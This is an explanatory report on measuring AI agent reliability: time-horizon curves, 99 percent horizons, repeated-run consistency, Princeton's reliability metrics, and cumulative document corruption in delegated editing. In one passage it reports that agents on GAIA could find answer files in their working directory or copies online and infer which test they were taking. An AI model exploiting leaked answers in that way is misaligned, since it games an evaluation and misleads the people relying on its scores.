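METR's log-logistic curve also implies a falling hazard when its slope, β, is 1 or less. It is hard to choose between this curve and the Weibull because they nearly coincide at moderate success rates. When Hamilton compared them model by model, each did better for seven models, though his combined analysis slightly favoured the log-logistic. Barry's note for METR (2026) tested both curves on task families left out of the fitting, and the curves predicted about equally well.

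### One agent, three answers

Suppose an agent has a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours (960 minutes) and an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes (186 minutes), close to the figures for Claude Mythos Preview.

The constant-hazard curve uses only the 50 percent point. Its 99 percent horizon is 960 minutes × ln(0.99)/ln(0.5), or 13.9 minutes. Its 80 percent horizon is 5 hours 9 minutes, so the curve does not match the measured figure even at 80 percent.

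The log-logistic curve uses both the 50 percent horizon, h = 960 minutes, and the 80 percent horizon, 186 minutes. Its 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), and 186/960 is 0.194, so β is about 0.84. The 99 percent horizon is then 960 × (1/99)^(1/β), or about 4.2 minutes.

The Weibull curve is also fitted to both the 50 and 80 percent points. Its horizon at success rate p is h × (ln(p)/ln(0.5))^(1/k), where h is the 50 percent horizon. Matching the 80 percent point requires a k of 0.69, which is within Hamilton's range for leading models, and gives a 99 percent horizon of about 2.1 minutes.

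| Success rate | Constant hazard | Log-logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 h | 16 h | 16 h |
| 80% | 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min | 3 h 6 min |
| 90% | 2 h 26 min | 1 h 11 min | 1 h 3 min |
| 99% | 14 min | 4 min | 2 min |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 16 seconds | 4 seconds |

An operator usually knows how long a job is and wants to know the success rate. On one-hour tasks, this agent would succeed 95.8 percent of the time with a constant hazard, 91.2 percent on the log-logistic curve and 90.3 percent on the Weibull. If the tax return discussed earlier takes a person an hour, the agent falls short of the required 97.1 percent on every curve. The choice of curve makes a larger relative difference to the failure rate on short jobs. On five-minute tasks, the agent would fail about 4 times in 1,000 with a constant hazard, 12 on the log-logistic curve and 18 on the Weibull.

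Errors in the measured horizons matter as much as the choice of curve. If the 80 percent horizon were four hours instead of 3 hours 6 minutes, the 99 percent horizon would more than double, to about 10 minutes on the log-logistic curve and 5 minutes on the Weibull. For Opus 4.6, two log-logistic curves fitted to the same results differ even more. METR's usual fit, with a separate slope for each model, implies a 99 percent horizon of about 20 seconds, while Barry's version, with one slope for all models, implies about two minutes.

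The example also understates how much the two curves differ in practice, because it makes both pass through the same two points. When Hamilton fitted each curve to the agents' full results, they differed slightly at moderate success rates and greatly at high ones. Ord reports that the 99 percent horizon was one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the log-logistic curve.

The curves can be badly wrong at 99 percent reliability, as applying them to people shows. The people METR timed had a 50 percent horizon of 98 minutes. With Hamilton's shape parameter of 0.37 for humans, their 99 percent horizon would be 0.06 seconds. A log-logistic curve through their success rates at 98 minutes and 16 hours gives about 1.5 seconds. Yet the HEART method puts a trained person's success on a completely familiar task at 99.96 percent, and most such tasks take far longer than 1.5 seconds.

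All three curves also assume that success approaches 100 percent as tasks get shorter, but Hamilton thinks even the best systems have a small background rate of random error. One of Barry's fits for METR allows for this by capping success at 99.5 percent. Barry based the cap loosely on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in 100 or 200 attempts. If agents have such a cap, they have no 99.9 percent horizon, because no task is short enough for them to complete that reliably.

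### Why METR reports no 99 percent horizon

Thomas Kwa writes in a note for METR that horizons at 99 percent reliability or higher "cannot be fit at all" without much larger and better sets of tasks. He estimates that METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, but its whole suite has only 228. The tasks must be diverse because a narrow set could leave out the kind of task that the agent fails at in real use.

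Measuring a 99 percent horizon would also require nearly perfect grading. If 2 percent of the tasks were broken or unfair, a flawless agent would score 98 percent, and METR would estimate a 99 percent horizon of zero for every model. METR adds on its website that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to measure reliably how long humans take.

Testing agents on more short tasks might not settle which curve is right, either. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 reasonably independent tasks to tell the curves apart where failures are as rare as one in 10,000. Even then, agents might fail differently on long tasks. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he calls 99 percent horizons "deeply uncertain". The 14, 4 and 2 minutes in the example are therefore best read as a measure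 of that uncertainty, and an operator could not use any of them to set a limit on task length.

### How long 99 percent trails 50 percent

The curves differ more in their estimates of how reliable agents are now than in their estimates of when agents will become reliable. If horizons at every success rate double at the same pace, the 80 and 99 percent horizons each trail the 50 percent horizon by a fixed delay.

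According to the web version of Ord's 2025 essay, time horizons at different success rates grow at the same rate only if each improvement divides the hazard by the same factor at every point in a task. This stretches the curve of success rate against task length without changing its shape. METR's 2025 data fitted this pattern well, with time horizons doubling every 212 days at 50 percent success and every 213 days at 80 percent. METR expects a similar trend at higher success rates but has not measured it.

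The table uses the agent from the example and a doubling time of four months, close to METR's recent figure of 131 days.

| Curve | 99% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Doublings between them | Delay | Extra delay for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 1/69 | 6.1 | 2.0 years | 13 months |
| Log-logistic | 1/230 | 7.8 | 2.6 years | 16 months |
| Weibull | 1/460 | 8.8 | 2.9 years | 19 months |

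The models' 99 percent horizons differ by a factor of nearly seven, but the delays between 50 and 99 percent reliability differ by only 11 months. By this calculation, agents would complete 16-hour tasks 99 percent of the time two to three years after first completing them half the time. Starting from the example agent, reaching 99 percent on one-hour tasks would take about 8 months with a constant hazard, 15 on the log-logistic curve and 19 on the Weibull.

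The estimated delay in reaching 99 percent reliability depends heavily on the doubling time. Ord used seven months, the long-run trend in METR's 2025 data, and got about four years with a constant hazard. With the same doubling time, the log-logistic and Weibull curves give 4.6 and 5.2 years.

The calculation is no longer valid if the curve changes shape as agents improve. In the OpenAI figures in the previous section, the 50 percent horizon more than doubled in seven months while the 80 percent horizon hardly grew, which may be a sign of such a change. If that continued, the 99 percent horizon would fall further behind the 50 percent horizon.

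The last column of the table is relevant to Andrej Karpathy's "march of nines", his claim that each additional nine takes the same amount of work. On each of the three curves, once failures are rare, adding a nine (cutting failures tenfold) on tasks of a fixed length always takes the same number of doublings. If doubling is steady, each nine therefore takes the same time, which is 13 to 19 months in the example. A seven-month doubling time would make it 23 to 34 months. Karpathy estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines in five years, or one every 20 to 30 months.

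The resemblance is loose, since Karpathy was unsure how many nines of reliability his team had covered and was talking about work, not time. If AI developers use more staff and computing power every year, equal time per nine means that each nine takes more work than the one before.

Self-driving may also be a poor guide to how fast agents will improve. In the interview, Patel objected that carmakers spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which language models now supply from the start. Karpathy replied that he wasn't sure how much of this the models really supply, because they still make mistakes and have many gaps. He suggested that general software work could be harder in some ways, since driving is only one of the thousands of things people do. He also recalled that a faultless demonstration ride in a Waymo car around 2014 had made him think self-driving was very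 close, but in October 2025 he still considered it far from finished.

### Whether agents get more reliable as they work

If an agent's hazard falls during a task, a manager has good reason to trust it more after three hours without a mistake. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that a success curve like METR's can't show that the hazard falls. Each task in the data has only one length, so the curve compares different tasks, and tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

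Mixing easy and hard tasks can make an agent's hazard appear to fall over time even when it is constant within every task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent would complete 73 percent of one-hour tasks, 45 percent of four-hour tasks and 42 percent of five-hour tasks. An analyst who treated these figures as a record of one process would conclude that the agent has a 27 percent chance of failing in the first hour but only a 7 percent chance of failing in the fifth, if it gets that far. The estimate falls because the agent fails most hard tasks early, so nearly all the runs that reach the fifth hour are on easy tasks.

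Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and demographers have known about the effect for decades. Zhao works out exactly which within-task hazards could produce the curve. In Zhao's model, each task's difficulty multiplies a Weibull hazard that all tasks share. Any within-task shape k at least as large as the slope β can then produce METR's log-logistic curve. The agent in the example has a β of 0.84, so its hazard within a task could be falling slightly, constant or rising steeply without changing the curve. The same holds for a Weibull curve, so Hamilton's values below 1 are only lower limits on the within-task shape.

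This weakens the case for preferring the Weibull curve as a description of how agents fail. It doesn't change the 99 percent horizons in the example, because an operator who picks tasks of a given length at random faces the average success rate, whatever produces it. If the hazard falls as a task proceeds, the operator should watch an agent most closely at the start, but if unequal difficulty explains the curve, it is more useful to find out which tasks are hard and not assign them to the agent.

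Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice on one task as to succeed once on an equally difficult task twice as long, because it runs the same risk for the same total time. If the hazard rises during a task, the equivalent single task is less than twice as long, because its second half is riskier than its first. If the hazard falls, the equivalent task is more than twice as long. In Zhao's model the multiplier is 2^(1/k), which is 1.4 when k is 2 and 4 when k is 0.5. An analyst can measure it by comparing the curve for one success with the curve for two.

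Zhao applied this to METR's two public sets of results, which cover 170 and 228 tasks. No model's 95 percent confidence interval for the multiplier lay entirely above 2 in any of the main analyses, so the repeated runs gave no evidence that hazards fall within tasks. Zhao classes five models in the older set as leading because their 50 percent horizons are at least 100 minutes. All five had intervals entirely below 2, which points to a rising hazard. GPT-5's multiplier, for example, was 1.23, with an interval from 1.09 to 1.45.

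The results are less consistent for the newer set. The interval lay below 2 for nine of the ten leading models when Zhao used all the tasks, but for none when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with people. Zhao could not establish why. The mix of tasks may differ between the two groups, or errors in the recorded times may distort the result.

These findings rest on several assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. One is that attempts at the same task are independent once its difficulty is taken into account. If a faulty server made several attempts fail together, the hazard would seem to rise even if it didn't. To check for this, Zhao repeated the analysis with pairs of attempts from batches that started at least an hour apart. The result for the five older models held, but in the newer set this check was possible for only five leading models, and three of them had intervals below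 2. The method also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, and that the success curve is log-logistic.

The hardest assumption to accept is that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one. Without that assumption, a low multiplier may only mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. An agent that always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the rest would have a multiplier of 1, the lowest possible, even if nobody had observed when in a task it failed. METR's data come close to this pattern, since repeated attempts at a task usually all passed or all failed.

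Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. Zhao discloses that AI assistants, mainly Claude, did much of the mathematical derivation, wrote the code and drafted the text, and reports personally checking the proofs and results. The argument that the curve can't reveal the hazard within a task follows from long-established mathematics. The evidence for a rising hazard is much more tentative, and Zhao presents it as conditional on the paper's assumptions.

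Pranay Mahendrakar had made a similar point informally in an October 2026 preprint, *Three hazards under one horizon*. According to Zhao, Mahendrakar argues that the constant-hazard, step-by-step and log-logistic accounts describe different levels of the same data, and recommends that evaluators publish how much success rates vary across tasks, measured from repeated attempts. According to the preprint's full title, the 50 percent trend barely depends on which account is right, but every forecast at high reliability does.

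An experiment could settle the question by giving agents the same task at several lengths, for example by stopping some attempts after one hour's worth of work and others after four. Zhao suggests also repeating the runs and deliberately inserting errors to see whether agents recover. Sinha and colleagues ran a simple version with their running-total test and found that accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, which amounts to a rising hazard. METR's public results can't be used for this check because they contain no task at more than one length.

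## What repeated runs show about agents' consistency

An operator who delegates the same kind of job every day needs to know whether an agent that succeeds once will succeed again. An average success rate doesn't show this, so researchers give an agent the same task several times and compare the results.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures with confusingly similar names summarise repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If an agent has probability p of completing a task and its attempts are independent, then

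pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

The score for a whole test is the average over its tasks, so agents that fail in different ways can get the same score. Two of the invoice agents described earlier both succeed on 90 percent of invoices, but one fails at random and the other always fails on the same tenth.

| Measure | Random failures | Fixed failures |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 90% | 90% |
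| At least one success in eight (pass@8) | Over 99.99% | 90% |
| Eight successes in eight (pass^8) | 43% | 90% |

Pass@k suits tasks where someone can recognise a good attempt and discard the rest, such as writing code that comes with a dependable test. When every attempt takes effect, as in paying refunds, pass^k is the more suitable measure.

The 2024 paper on τ-bench (tau-bench), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, which measures how often an agent succeeds at the same task k times in a row. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites its result for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which succeeded 61 percent of the time on a single attempt but only 25 percent of the time on eight in a row. If GPT-4o had had the same 61 percent chance on every task, the figure for eight in a row would have been about 2 percent. If it had always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the rest, the figure would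 have stayed at 61 percent. The actual result lies between the two, so GPT-4o was much more reliable on some tasks than on others, but it also failed unpredictably on many.

### A time horizon for four successes in a row

METR's 50 percent horizon measures success on single attempts. *Beyond pass@1* objects that such a figure can't distinguish an agent with a dependable method from one that does well on some runs and fails badly on others. A stricter horizon would be the task length at which an agent has a 50 percent chance of succeeding in four out of four attempts.

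An agent's four-run horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in all four runs on half the tasks. How much shorter this is than its 50 percent horizon depends on whether its failures are spread evenly across tasks or concentrated in some of them. If the agent had the same chance of success on every task of a given length, it would need to succeed on 84 percent of single attempts (the fourth root of one half) to pass all four runs half the time, so its four-run horizon would be shorter than its 80 percent horizon. If it always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others, its four-run horizon would equal its 50 percent horizon.

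GPT-5 is closer to always succeeding or always failing at a given task than to having an even chance on each attempt. Among tasks near its 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third. Its chance of four successes in a row on a randomly chosen task from this group is therefore at least about one in three, compared with 6 percent if every attempt were a coin toss.

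Zhao estimated that two successes on one task were about as hard for GPT-5 as one success on a task 1.23 times as long. In Zhao's model, four successes are then as hard as one success on a task 1.23², or 1.51, times as long. This shortens GPT-5's horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes for one run to roughly 1 hour 31 minutes for four, with a range of 1 hour 5 minutes to 1 hour 55 minutes based on Zhao's confidence interval for the multiplier. The four-run figure depends on the model being right, because it extrapolates from a result for pairs of runs. Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría's October 2026 preprint *The reliability gap*, which Zhao cites, also links consistency over repeated trials to the "deployable autonomy horizon" in its title.

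By this estimate, requiring four successes in a row shortens GPT-5's horizon by about a third, much less than raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 percent does. But the estimate applies only to exact repeats of one task. A weekly report with new data and new complications is closer to a different task each week, and an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing each of four unrelated tasks will complete all four only about 6 percent of the time.

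### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University used repeated runs in a broader study of reliability. They took four dimensions from safety engineering and divided them into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Metric | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Types of action | The agent takes the same kinds of action each time |
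| Consistency | Order of actions | The agent takes them in the same order |
| Consistency | Resources | Time and cost stay steady |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy holds up when tools fail |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy holds up when data formats and tool names change |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy holds up when someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
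| Predictability | Discrimination | The agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails |
| Predictability | Brier score | Confidence is accurate overall (combines the two above) |
| Safety | Compliance | The agent seldom breaks a rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | Violations are mild when they happen |

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1 percent.

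An agent's outcome consistency on a task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of its attempts that succeed. If an airline's agent correctly approves a refund request on three attempts out of five and denies it on the other two, p̂ is 0.6 and the score is (1.2 − 1)², or 0.04. Four approvals out of five would score 0.36, and five out of five would score 1. The agent's overall score is the average across tasks.

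The formula in the study's first preprint gave zero to every task with mixed results, so four approvals out of five scored the same as three. The researchers corrected the mistake for the final version after four readers independently pointed it out, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website that publishes the study's results.

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. People typically get more than 90 percent of them right. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers and succeeds only if the bookings database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used the remaining 26.

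The researchers set the models' temperature to zero where they could, so that a model always chooses its most likely next word. Results can still vary because servers carry out the arithmetic in slightly different ways. Agents that need a higher temperature for their best accuracy may be less consistent in use than in this study.

The researchers tested agents on only two sets of tasks, a narrow sample of what agents do, and used only one scaffold (the program that connects a model to its tools) for each set. Commercial coding agents such as Claude Code use more elaborate scaffolds, and their reliability could be quite different. The researchers plan to test these scaffolds.

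### How often the same task gets the same result

Rabanser and colleagues found that over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Averaged over both benchmarks, the least accurate agent succeeded on 16.7 percent of tasks and scored 0.69 for reliability, while the most accurate succeeded on 80 percent and scored 0.85.

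Outcome consistency is only loosely linked to accuracy. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, consistency scores range from 0.58 to 0.84. Claude 3 Haiku, an early 2024 model that answers 12.9 percent of the questions correctly, shares the top score with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which answers 79.2 percent correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answers 62.8 percent correctly, nearly double GPT-5.2's 33.2 percent, but its consistency score is 0.60, compared with 0.58 for GPT-5.2.

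An agent can score well on this measure by failing every time, and the τ-bench results show how much that matters. The paper describes five runs of each task, but the published τ-bench figures fit three. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page gives a success rate of 79.5 percent, which is 62 successes in 78 attempts (26 tasks, three runs each). Five runs would make 130 attempts, and no whole number of successes out of 130 gives that percentage. With three runs, any task with mixed results scores 1/9, so readers can calculate the number of such tasks from the average score and then estimate, to within a few, how many tasks the agent passed every time.

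The table applies this to GPT-5.5, the Google models on Princeton's *Provider* page, and two older models covered in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Model | Released | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results (of 26) | Tasks passed every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.76 | 7 | 1 to 3 |
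| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 71.8% | 0.66 | 10 | 12 to 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.79 | 6 | 12 or 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 82.1% | 0.79 | 6 | 18 or 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 5 | 18 or 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 80.8% | 0.86 | 4 | 19 |

Claude 3 Haiku was fairly consistent because it failed at least 16 of the 26 tasks every time. Newer agents pass many more tasks every time, but the consistency score doesn't reflect this progress because the researchers designed it to be separate from accuracy. A separate score helps a developer decide what to fix, but an operator choosing an agent should look at pass^k, which counts only repeated success.

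The three newest models in the table still gave mixed results on four to six of the 26 tasks. An operator could have learned little from a single trial of one of those tasks about how the next attempt would go. The models' success rates of about 80 percent are also below the 91 percent required in the earlier refund example, and much further below the 99.9 to 99.999 percent that Rabanser and colleagues want for high-stakes autonomy.

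The agents' methods vary between runs more than their results might suggest. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scores 0.71 for repeating the same types of action and 0.53 for repeating them in the same order. All 15 models score lower on order. When the order of steps changes, an agent is harder to audit, even if the result is right, and its work is harder to undo. Costs also vary between runs, especially on GAIA.

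Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task, so its runs vary more. If they are right, developers can't rely on larger models alone to make agents consistent.

Before publishing the final results, the Princeton researchers fixed three problems with GAIA. Agents could find the correct answers in a file in their working directory or on websites that host copies of the questions, and they could tell from a folder name which test they were taking. After the first preprint, the researchers also tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, but not Claude Opus 4.8. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable overall than their predecessors.

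### Reworded requests and failing tools

Customers don't all phrase a request the same way, so Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five new versions of each task, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments but the same meaning. Prompt robustness is an agent's accuracy on these versions divided by its accuracy on the originals. On GAIA it ranges from 0.66 to 1.00. Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 0.88, so its accuracy falls from about 79 to 70 percent when the wording changes.

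Most leading models lose little accuracy on τ-bench when the wording changes. The researchers think the benchmark's small set of permitted actions limits the damage a misreading can do. On GAIA, however, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a completely different web search and never recover. An operator who tests an agent only with clearly worded requests may therefore overestimate how well it will handle real ones, particularly in open-ended work.

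Agents seem much better at coping with faulty tools. The researchers gave each tool call a 20 percent probability of failing, mostly through timeouts, server errors and request limits. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 models kept at least 95 percent of their accuracy, while GPT-5.2 kept 62 percent.

This test exposes agents to fewer errors than it seems to. In the published pseudocode, the test program retries a failed call up to three times before passing an error to the agent. The first retry has a 30 percent chance of success, the second 50 percent and the third 70 percent. All three fail about one time in ten, and only about 2 percent of all calls return an error that the agent has to handle. High scores therefore show that agents can cope with occasional faults, but not that they could work through a long outage.

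Changes in data format did little harm either. In one case, Rabanser and colleagues renamed a database field from "flight_number" to "flightNumber" and rewrote the departure time from 14:00 to 2:00 PM. They warn that their changes cover only part of what happens in use, where a company might replace its whole booking system.

### Confidence and broken rules

An inconsistent agent would be easier to use if it could identify its failed attempts. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration is how closely these ratings match the agent's success rate. An agent that rates its confidence at 90 but succeeds only 55 percent of the time is badly calibrated.

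Calibration is much better in recent models. On τ-bench it rose from 0.33 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.73 for GPT-5.2 and 0.89 for GPT-5.5. Some agents had looked more overconfident than they were because some answer keys were wrong, so confident, correct answers were scored as mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration score is 0.56 on the original τ-bench tasks and 0.77 on the 26 verified ones.

An agent can be well calibrated without helping an operator decide which tasks to check. If it succeeds on 80 percent of tasks and reports 80 percent confidence on every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't show which tasks it is more likely to have failed. Discrimination measures how well the ratings separate successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so random ratings score 0.5.

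Progress on discrimination is uneven. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 scores 0.72, up from 0.57 for GPT-5.2. On GAIA, the score fell from 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.57 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, although the newer model is far more accurate. An operator who sends the less confident half of Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers to a person would catch only slightly more errors than one who sends a random half.

The safety metrics improved too. A separate model, GPT-4o, searched the record of each τ-bench attempt for rule violations, such as skipping an identity check, cancelling a booking without the customer's request or, most often, getting a charge or refund wrong. It found them in 64 percent of Claude 3 Haiku's attempts and about 6 percent of GPT-5.5's.

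GPT-5.5 committed few violations, but their average severity was 0.6, slightly worse than medium on the researchers' scale of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The researchers acknowledge that a model acting as judge makes mistakes. The judge here, GPT-4o, is older than most of the models it assessed, so it may have missed subtle violations or flagged harmless behaviour.

### Whether enough accuracy makes consistency redundant

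Rabanser and colleagues argue that consistency is worth measuring separately from accuracy because current agents are far from perfect. They accept that making an agent perfectly accurate would also make it perfectly consistent. Until then, two agents with the same accuracy can differ in consistency, as the two invoice agents do. The researchers add that an agent's accuracy can drop sharply when someone rewords the questions, which its accuracy on the original questions doesn't show.

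Calculating pass^k shows how quickly inconsistency across repeated runs becomes less of a problem as accuracy rises. An agent's pass^8 is its chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task. If attempts at each task are independent, then for a given average success rate, pass^8 is lowest when every task has the same chance of success and highest when the agent always fails on the same tasks and always succeeds on the rest.

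| Average success rate | Lowest possible pass^8 | Highest possible pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 80% |
| 99% | 92% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.9% |

The pattern of failures matters a great deal at an 80 percent success rate, which the newest agents reach on τ-bench, but only modestly at 99 percent. The objection is therefore correct about agents that succeed 99 percent of the time, but nobody has yet shown that such agents exist for this kind of work.

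Consistency isn't always an advantage. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent for brainstorming should produce different ideas each time, and that an agent which always takes the same route may handle obstacles badly. They suggest that users leave out any metric that conflicts with the purpose of the work.

### Twenty edits to one document

In the tests so far, every attempt starts afresh, so a failed run can't damage the next one. But in much delegated work errors can carry over from one round to the next, such as when a person asks an agent to revise the same document many times.

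*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), a Microsoft Research paper, introduces DELEGATE-52, a test that simulates long editing jobs in 52 professional fields, including programming, crystallography and music notation. After 20 interactions, the best current models had corrupted an average of about 25 percent of a document's content.

If an agent corrupts a quarter of a document over 20 rounds, the measured average, it corrupts about 1.4 percent per round at a steady rate, since 0.986^20 is about 0.75. A reviewer might accept each round as nearly perfect and miss the accumulated damage. To keep 98 percent of the content intact after 20 rounds, an agent could corrupt only about 0.1 percent per round, about a fourteenth of the average rate.

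The losses were uneven. Laban and colleagues found that the models made few errors, but that the errors were severe and nothing alerted the user to them. Suppose an agent maintains a 200-line parts list. It might make several clean edits and then garble 30 lines in one round. A manager who checked only the early rounds would miss the damage, and so would one who checked only the lines the agent was supposed to change, if the damage was elsewhere in the file.

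Giving the models software tools, as agents have, did not improve the results. The damage was worse in longer documents, over longer series of edits, and when the models were also given irrelevant files. These conditions are normal in an office, where a contract or budget may go through dozens of revisions in a folder full of old drafts.

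## Whether ordinary errors or novel situations cause most failures

The models that corrupted documents in DELEGATE-52 were doing ordinary work, but an agent can also fail in an unfamiliar situation, such as the ash cloud in the earlier example. Developers can reduce routine errors by training better models on more tasks of the same kind. For situations that nobody foresaw, an operator may have to limit what the agent can do or pass unusual cases to a person. Which remedy deserves more effort depends partly on how reliable the agent already is.

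### Splitting the failure rate

Let q be the share of an agent's tasks that are novel. If the agent fails on a share a of the novel tasks and a share b of the ordinary ones, its overall failure rate is

qa + (1 − q)b.

Suppose 2 percent of tasks are novel and the agent fails on half of them. Those failures add one percentage point to the overall failure rate, however well the agent performs on the other tasks.

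| Failure rate on ordinary tasks | Points from ordinary tasks | Points from novel tasks | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9 | 1.0 | 94.1% |
| 1% | 0.98 | 1.0 | 98.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.098 | 1.0 | 98.9% |
| 0% | 0 | 1.0 | 99.0% |

If the agent fails on 5 percent of ordinary tasks, those tasks account for about five of every six failures, and halving that failure rate would help more than eliminating every failure on novel tasks. If it fails on only 0.1 percent of ordinary tasks, novel tasks account for ten of every eleven failures. Further work on ordinary errors would then help little, because even a perfect record on ordinary tasks would leave the agent's overall success rate at 99 percent.

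With this mix of work, an agent could reach the 97.1 percent needed for the tax return discussed earlier by getting its failure rate on ordinary tasks below about 2 percent. To reach the 99.8 percent needed for the database change or the 99.9 percent needed for the prescription, it would also have to fail less often on novel tasks. Even if it never failed on ordinary tasks, it could reach 99.9 percent only by failing on no more than one novel task in 20.

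The formula also limits how many failures novelty can explain, because there can't be more failures on novel tasks than there are novel tasks. The newest agents in the Princeton study failed about 20 of every 100 attempts at simulated airline requests. If 2 of those 100 requests had been novel, at least 18 of the failures would have been on ordinary ones. Novelty could explain most of the failures only if more than a tenth of the requests were novel. For an agent that fails this often at routine work, ordinary errors are very probably the larger problem.

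### Slips on easy and familiar work

Agents sometimes fail tasks far below their usual limit. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours, but in Alexander Barry's test, described earlier, its failures on tasks under 15 minutes nearly halved its 80 percent horizon.

Part of that result comes from the way METR fits its curve, so it doesn't mean that slips on easy tasks cause half of the model's unreliability. The penalty for each failure is the negative logarithm of the failure's predicted probability, so a failure with a predicted probability of 1 in 1,000 counts three times as much as one with a probability of 1 in 10. Barry notes that a 90 percent score on tasks with a predicted success rate of 99.9 percent can make the whole curve shallower. A few slips can therefore move the 80 percent horizon a long way. A short task can also be unfamiliar, since a ten-minute job might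 involve an obscure file format.

Simple questions give cleaner evidence, as long as the answer key is right. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) re-examined fifteen older benchmarks covering school maths, logic, reading comprehension and similar skills. Developers had largely stopped using such tests once models scored 90 to 95 percent, because they blamed the remaining errors on wrong answer keys and badly written questions.

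The researchers gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers in the answer key and removed questions that were ambiguous or contradictory. These faults explained about three-quarters of the apparent errors on one set of maths word problems and about half on another. The rest were real mistakes. For example, most models failed a question about someone who stirred coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Asked what "it" was, they chose the pen instead of the coffee.

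The best model in the study, OpenAI's o1, got 0.75 percent of the cleaned questions wrong on average. It made 3 mistakes on 1,236 maths questions (about 0.2 percent), but 5 on 195 questions about what a pronoun refers to (2.6 percent). In the example above, ordinary errors and novelty cause equal numbers of failures when the ordinary failure rate is about 1 percent. By that standard, novelty would cause more of o1's failures than ordinary errors in school maths, but not in understanding pronouns. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so these rates are too old to describe current models.

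### Many small steps

A job with many steps gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. Sinha and colleagues isolated such mistakes in their running-total test by giving models the plan and all the facts. Models were much more accurate when they only had to look up values or only add them than when they had to do both.

The researchers also measured the longest list of words that a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. If slips are independent and any slip makes the total wrong, the rate of slips per step can be calculated from that length.

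| Model | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied slips |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in about 9,800 steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in about 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in about 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in about 540 |

These are 2025 models and the task is artificial, but even at GPT-5's success rate of close to 99.99 percent per step, about 1 percent of 100-step jobs would fail. Ordinary errors would then cause about as many failures as the novel tasks in the example.

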